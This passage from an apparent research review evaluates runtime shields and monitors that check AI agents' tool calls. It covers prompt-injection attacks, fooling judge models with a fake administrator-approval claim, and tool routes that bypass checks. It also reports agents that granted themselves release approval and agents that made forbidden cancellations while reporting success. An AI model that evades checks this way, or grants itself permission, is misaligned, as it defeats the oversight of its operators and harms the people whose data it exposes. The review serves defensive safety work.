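| One of the three checks | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Two of the three checks | 3 to 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Simple check of each call | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The two settings of the full shield differ on only one attack, which targets an unmarked casualty record. The narrower setting passes that attack to an operator. The table counts this as a successful attack, although an operator might have stopped it, so the test doesn't show how well escalation works. Nine harmless runs are also too few to show whether the stricter setting causes occasional false alarms.

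The strict setting was tested on only nine attacks, so the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 29.9%. Kekatos and colleagues therefore generated 400 more scenarios, both attacks and harmless variants, by varying distances, deadlines, approvals and the wording of records. The shield missed no attacks (95% interval 0 to 1.8%) and refused no harmless runs (0 to 2.0%). A second set of 400, about supply convoys, gave the same result, but its attacks were designed to match the medical ones, so it isn't independent confirmation.

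The generated scenarios also exposed a mistake in the shield. It looked up approvals under one name when an agent opened a data feed and under another when the agent sent a record directly, so it refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a feed. The nine handwritten attacks could not reveal this because the only one that opened a feed had no approval under either name. The zero rate of false refusals is for the repaired shield.

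These results show that the shield handles variations on attacks its designers anticipated. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the attacks against their own rules, and they acknowledge that such a test favors the shield. The text check is a fixed list of phrases, so an attacker who paraphrases can get past it. They also reconstructed the simple check themselves rather than using a published product.

A shield also needs a record of the run to enforce rules about personal data. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) tested a monitor for four principles of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under these principles, an agent must have consent, use data only for declared purposes, collect no more than it needs, and not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for erasure. They ran 400 attack dialogues against each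 of four agents, for shopping, air travel, medicine and opening bank accounts. The agents ran on gpt-4o-mini and had instructions never to refuse, so that the test measured only the monitor.

Without a monitor, the shopping agent sent marketing e-mail without consent in all 100 dialogues designed to provoke this. With Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal data, the agent still did so in 98. Presidio can find an e-mail address in a message but has no record of whether the customer agreed to its use. A simple filter that blocked sensitive types of data was too strict for the banking agent. It blocked 98% of ordinary requests, since opening an account requires identity data.

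Kahani and colleagues' own monitor let no violation through and blocked no harmless dialogue when it received correct labels for the data in each event. They note that this follows from its design, because its rules flag every violation that appears in a correctly labelled record. The result confirms that the program works, but it can't be used to predict how the monitor would perform with real labels.

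The definition of a violation is also open to dispute. Kahani and colleagues gave the text of the regulation to gpt-4o-mini, the same model that ran the agents, and asked it to judge a sample of the violations. Its judgments matched their criterion in 88% of cases overall but only 71% of consent cases, where it is unclear when a message sent through a support channel needs separate consent.

### What refusals cost

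Running the checks takes almost no time. Kekatos and colleagues measured an average of 5.2 microseconds per event. Liu and colleagues measured 0.34 milliseconds per shell command for CARE without its language-model judge and 2.32 milliseconds with it. This delay is a smaller problem than what the agent does, or fails to do, after a refusal.

Kekatos and colleagues simulated 400 missions in which a scripted planner had to get a casualty's record to a medical facility. The planner tried to minimise evacuation time and had no information about the rules on releasing records. In 79 missions, no permitted facility was reachable.

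| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The run broke a rule | 77.0% | 0% (0 to 1.0%) |
| The record arrived | 100% | 85.0% (81.2 to 88.2%) |
| The record arrived and the run broke no rule | 23.0% | 85.0% |

When only permitted deliveries count as successes, the shield raised the success rate from 23% to 85%. It refused at least one tool call in each of 308 missions. In 80.5% of these (interval 75.7 to 84.6%), the planner found a permitted way to deliver the record. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so giving up was the right outcome. The typical mission took two more tool calls and one more round of planning.

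The recovery rate depends heavily on the planner, which was scripted to try the next facility when the location was the problem and to seek authorisation when an approval was missing. A language model might misread the refusal or repeat the same call. The simulation also did not test the presumptive verdicts, because every record in it had a clear marking.

In a smaller test, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the script with Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and ran 12 episodes in each of four conditions. In attacked episodes, they added a malicious instruction to the model's input. The agent reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 attacked episodes without the shield (interval 25.4 to 74.6%) and in none of 12 with it (0 to 24.2%). In harmless episodes, it reached that state once without the shield and never with it.

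The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per attacked episode and 4.6 per harmless one. The agent could plan around refusals, so they did not necessarily make harmless tasks fail, but they show that a clumsy model can run into a shield often even when nobody attacks it. Twelve episodes with one small model show that the shield works on calls a real model produces, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

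Ray ran a much larger test, with 949 episodes in each condition and an agent based on a model of 7 billion parameters. The episodes came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. A language model judged each call before the agent could make it. Ray compared a strict gate, whose judge had 3 billion parameters, with a lighter one, whose judge had 7 billion:

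| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded (95% interval) | Tasks completed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% (3.6 to 6.3%) | 25.4% (22.7 to 28.3%) |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% (2.2 to 4.5%) | 24.3% (21.7 to 27.2%) |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% (0.2 to 1.1%) | 18.0% (15.7 to 20.6%) |

The strict gate prevented most attacks but blocked nearly four calls in five, and the agent completed about 29% fewer tasks. The lighter gate did little harm, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks without any gate, so the size of the trade-off may differ for a more capable agent.

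Ray also repeated 389 tasks with and without each gate, to find attacks that succeeded in only one of the two runs:

| Gate | Succeeded only without the gate | Succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |

The lighter gate stopped 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray concludes that blocking a call changes what the agent does next. Some of these differences would also appear without a gate if the agent's behaviour varied by chance from run to run. Either way, counting only the attacks a gate stops exaggerates its benefit.

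A narrow shield can have little effect on an agent's success at harmless tasks. Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 such tasks that required shell commands, with up to five turns for each. The agent solved 65.3% without a shield and the same share with CARE, which refused four commands in total. With Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier from IBM that refused 529 commands in the same test, the agent solved 49.3%.

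### When blocking raises task success

A shield can also help an agent complete its task by blocking a forbidden action that would have spoiled the result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, showed this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error message and report success. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

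In one test, four fixed checks read the database before each change. If a check refused a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else. The agent, gpt-4o-mini, attempted all 50 tasks five times each. Its success rate rose from 29.6% without the checks to 42.0% with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (interval 4.0 to 21.2). When the test was repeated with 15 new runs per task, the gain was 12.3 points. The share of tasks the agent could be expected to solve five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%.

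Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues then compared each refusal with a reference solution. A refusal counts as correct if the reference solution also avoids the blocked change. They also removed the checks one at a time, from a set that included a fifth check that the main test didn't use:

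| Check | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| The baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | +4 points |
| The rules for basic economy (fifth check) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |

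The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals because it applied the allowance incorrectly, though it was as deterministic as the other checks. The passenger check was always right, yet success went up when it was removed. The changes in the last column are small compared with the 17-point width of the interval for the overall gain, so they may be due to chance. A correct refusal also doesn't help if the agent can't find a permitted alternative. In one task the agent ran into the same refusal repeatedly and failed all five times.

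The cancellation check helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several model settings, agents with the check solved this task 16 times out of 16, while agents without it solved it at most once in 16. The check reads the booking itself, so what the customer says doesn't affect it.

The stronger model gpt-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and the checks refused calls in 43 of its 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the checks, but the interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody has repeated the test. On three tasks where the checks intervened, the model did worse than it had without them.

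Reddy and colleagues looked for the limits of the effect with two comparison tests. In the retail version of the benchmark, the tools already refuse forbidden requests, so an extra check is mostly redundant. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a programming error blocked corrected requests. In a general benchmark of tool calls, a check that the requested tool exists refused nothing in 200 cases.

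The choice of tasks matters just as much. On eight airline tasks chosen because they often provoke violations, the same checks raised success by 30 points, compared with 12.4 on the full set. The checks are therefore likely to help only where the tools don't enforce the policy and agents attempt actions that violate it.

The repetition of the main result used new random seeds but the same 50 tasks, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks for that benchmark's policy. They did not test whether repeating the rules prominently in the agent's instructions would work as well. Part of the gain may also come from the explanation that accompanies each refusal rather than from the block itself.

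### Wrong evidence and fallible judges

Fixed checks seem to apply their rules reliably. Kekatos and colleagues compared their timing check with MonPoly, an established monitoring program, and both programs reported violations at the same six moments. Kahani and colleagues found no disagreement between their monitor and MonPoly on 400 runs. But these comparisons would not reveal errors in the records, because both programs checked the same ones.

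Kahani and colleagues measured how much a wrong record matters. Their monitor depends on a component that labels the types of data in each event, such as an address or a health record. They randomly removed some labels to see how many violations the monitor would miss, and added false ones to see how many harmless dialogues it would block. The table gives the worst result for any of the four agents and, for missed violations, any type of attack:

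| Label errors | Violations missed | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The rule against using data for undeclared purposes was unaffected, because it depends on a call's purpose and the test disturbed only data types. The test's errors were random, but an attacker could deliberately phrase a message so that the component missed one important label. Kahani and colleagues recommend blocking a call when its data type is ambiguous, which is the cautious response to an unresolved verdict.

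CARE asks a language model to judge doubtful cases, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 shell commands, 220 of them dangerous. It detected 75.9% of the dangerous commands both with and without the judge. The judge decided only 23 cases and released three harmless file transfers. This reduced false blocks from 1.8% to 0.9% of the harmless commands, but the difference was not statistically significant.

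The picture changed with commands that a language model wrote when prompted to carry out attacks. Liu and colleagues ran 600 of these in a sandbox and counted how many passed the shield and worked:

| Shield | Commands that passed and worked |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| CARE without the judge | 37.3% |
| CARE with the judge | 52.5% |

The judge released many dangerous commands that the fixed rules had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because Qwen3-Coder both wrote and judged the commands, so it may have classified their wording as normal. They haven't tested a judge from another model family on these commands. The version without a judge is safer for an operator who worries more about attacks than about false alarms.

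A low rate of false blocks can still mean many interruptions if dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous. With its judge, CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous commands, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be false. In three further test sets, the rate of false blocks was between 8% and 13%. Those sets included harmless commands chosen because they look dangerous, so the rate should be lower in everyday use.

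When the minimum risk score for a suspicious command is lowered from 0.15 to 0.10, the version of CARE without a judge detects 96.8% of dangerous commands, up from 75.9%, but blocks 23.1% of harmless ones, up from 1.8%. The lower threshold is only practical if a reliable judge or a person can clear the harmless commands it flags.

Ray tested how easily an attacker can mislead a judge by appending a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges. Judges should therefore get approvals from a trusted record, not from the text under review.

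Ray also tried to set thresholds that guarantee a low miss rate, using 23 judges and 132 short task descriptions from AgentDojo, 35 of which described attacks. For a miss rate of at most 5%, the method made every judge block everything because the sample was too small. Ray used half of the 35 attacks to set the threshold, and with 17 examples the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without blocking everything is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. For a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless descriptions (interval 66.0 to 90.1%).

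### Tools that bypass the check

A correct rule gives no protection if the agent can reach the same result with a tool that the shield doesn't check. Kekatos and colleagues found three such tools in their own system. The shield blocked the agent from opening a data feed that would expose a casualty record to a partner's server. But the agent could copy the record directly to that server, because the location check did not cover the copying tool. It could also open the feed before creating the record. A language model took this second route by accident during a test run.

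The shield also did not yet check who had issued an approval, so the agent granted itself permission to release a record and then released it. In some of these cases, the location check still prevented the forbidden outcome.

Kekatos and colleagues found these gaps only after they had finished the rest of their evaluation, then closed them and repeated all the measurements. Their attack suites had shown perfect results for a shield with open bypasses because none of the attacks used those bypasses. Tests of known attacks can't replace a separate test of coverage, which they have since added. For every tool that can place a record somewhere, they try a forbidden location and check that the shield refuses.

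The office assistant's approval rule has the same weak points. The rule is useless if the assistant can send text to clients through calendar invitations that nobody checks, or if it can write to the approval log. A designer has to list every tool that could produce the forbidden effect and every way an approval could enter the record, and update the list as the agent gains new tools.

### Can a model tell which rules a fixed check can settle?

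Before a shield can evaluate a rule, someone has to decide whether a program can settle it or it needs judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the designer leaves that part to a program too, the program may accept any disclosure that mentions a conflict. The shield then returns "satisfied" when its verdict should have been unresolved, and no person reviews the case.

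An agent that works under many outside regulations may face too many rules for people to sort by hand. Rhodes, who works for Confidential Core AI, tested whether language models could sort them. He split rules into 832 conditions and asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to label each one as checkable by a fixed procedure or as a matter of judgement. He measured their agreement with kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

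| Source of the conditions | Agreement between pairs of models (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Clear cases | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Rules for an AI agent | 0.38 to 0.64 |
| Regulatory texts | 0.20 to 0.50 |

None of the four models was consistently cautious. GPT-4o wrongly labelled as checkable only 1% of the judgement conditions in regulatory texts, the lowest rate of the four, but 71% of those in the rules for an AI agent, the highest rate. Rhodes suggests that agent rules look mechanical because they mention fields such as "customer consent logged". GPT-4o also reversed 44% of its labels for borderline conditions when a program reworded them without changing their meaning, compared with 7% for clear cases.

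Accepting only the conditions that all four models label checkable helps more with regulatory texts than with agent rules. These unanimous labels were right for 97% of the conditions from regulatory texts but only 83% of those from the agent rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulatory texts but did not make the labels more accurate.

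The figures for the agent rules come from only 24 judgement conditions. For the real rule texts, the labels treated as correct also came from a language model, so the error rates are less certain than the disagreement between models, which doesn't depend on those labels. A person sorted a further 53 financial rules without seeing the models' answers, and agreement between the models on those rules was similarly low.

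Rhodes therefore uses unanimous agreement only to select candidate conditions. The system then writes and tests a check for each one. The check must read only fields that the agent cannot write, and its answer must change when those fields change but not when the record is reworded. These tests remove most of the conditions that the models had wrongly accepted, but they also reject some that a fixed check could have settled, and those go to a judge or a person.
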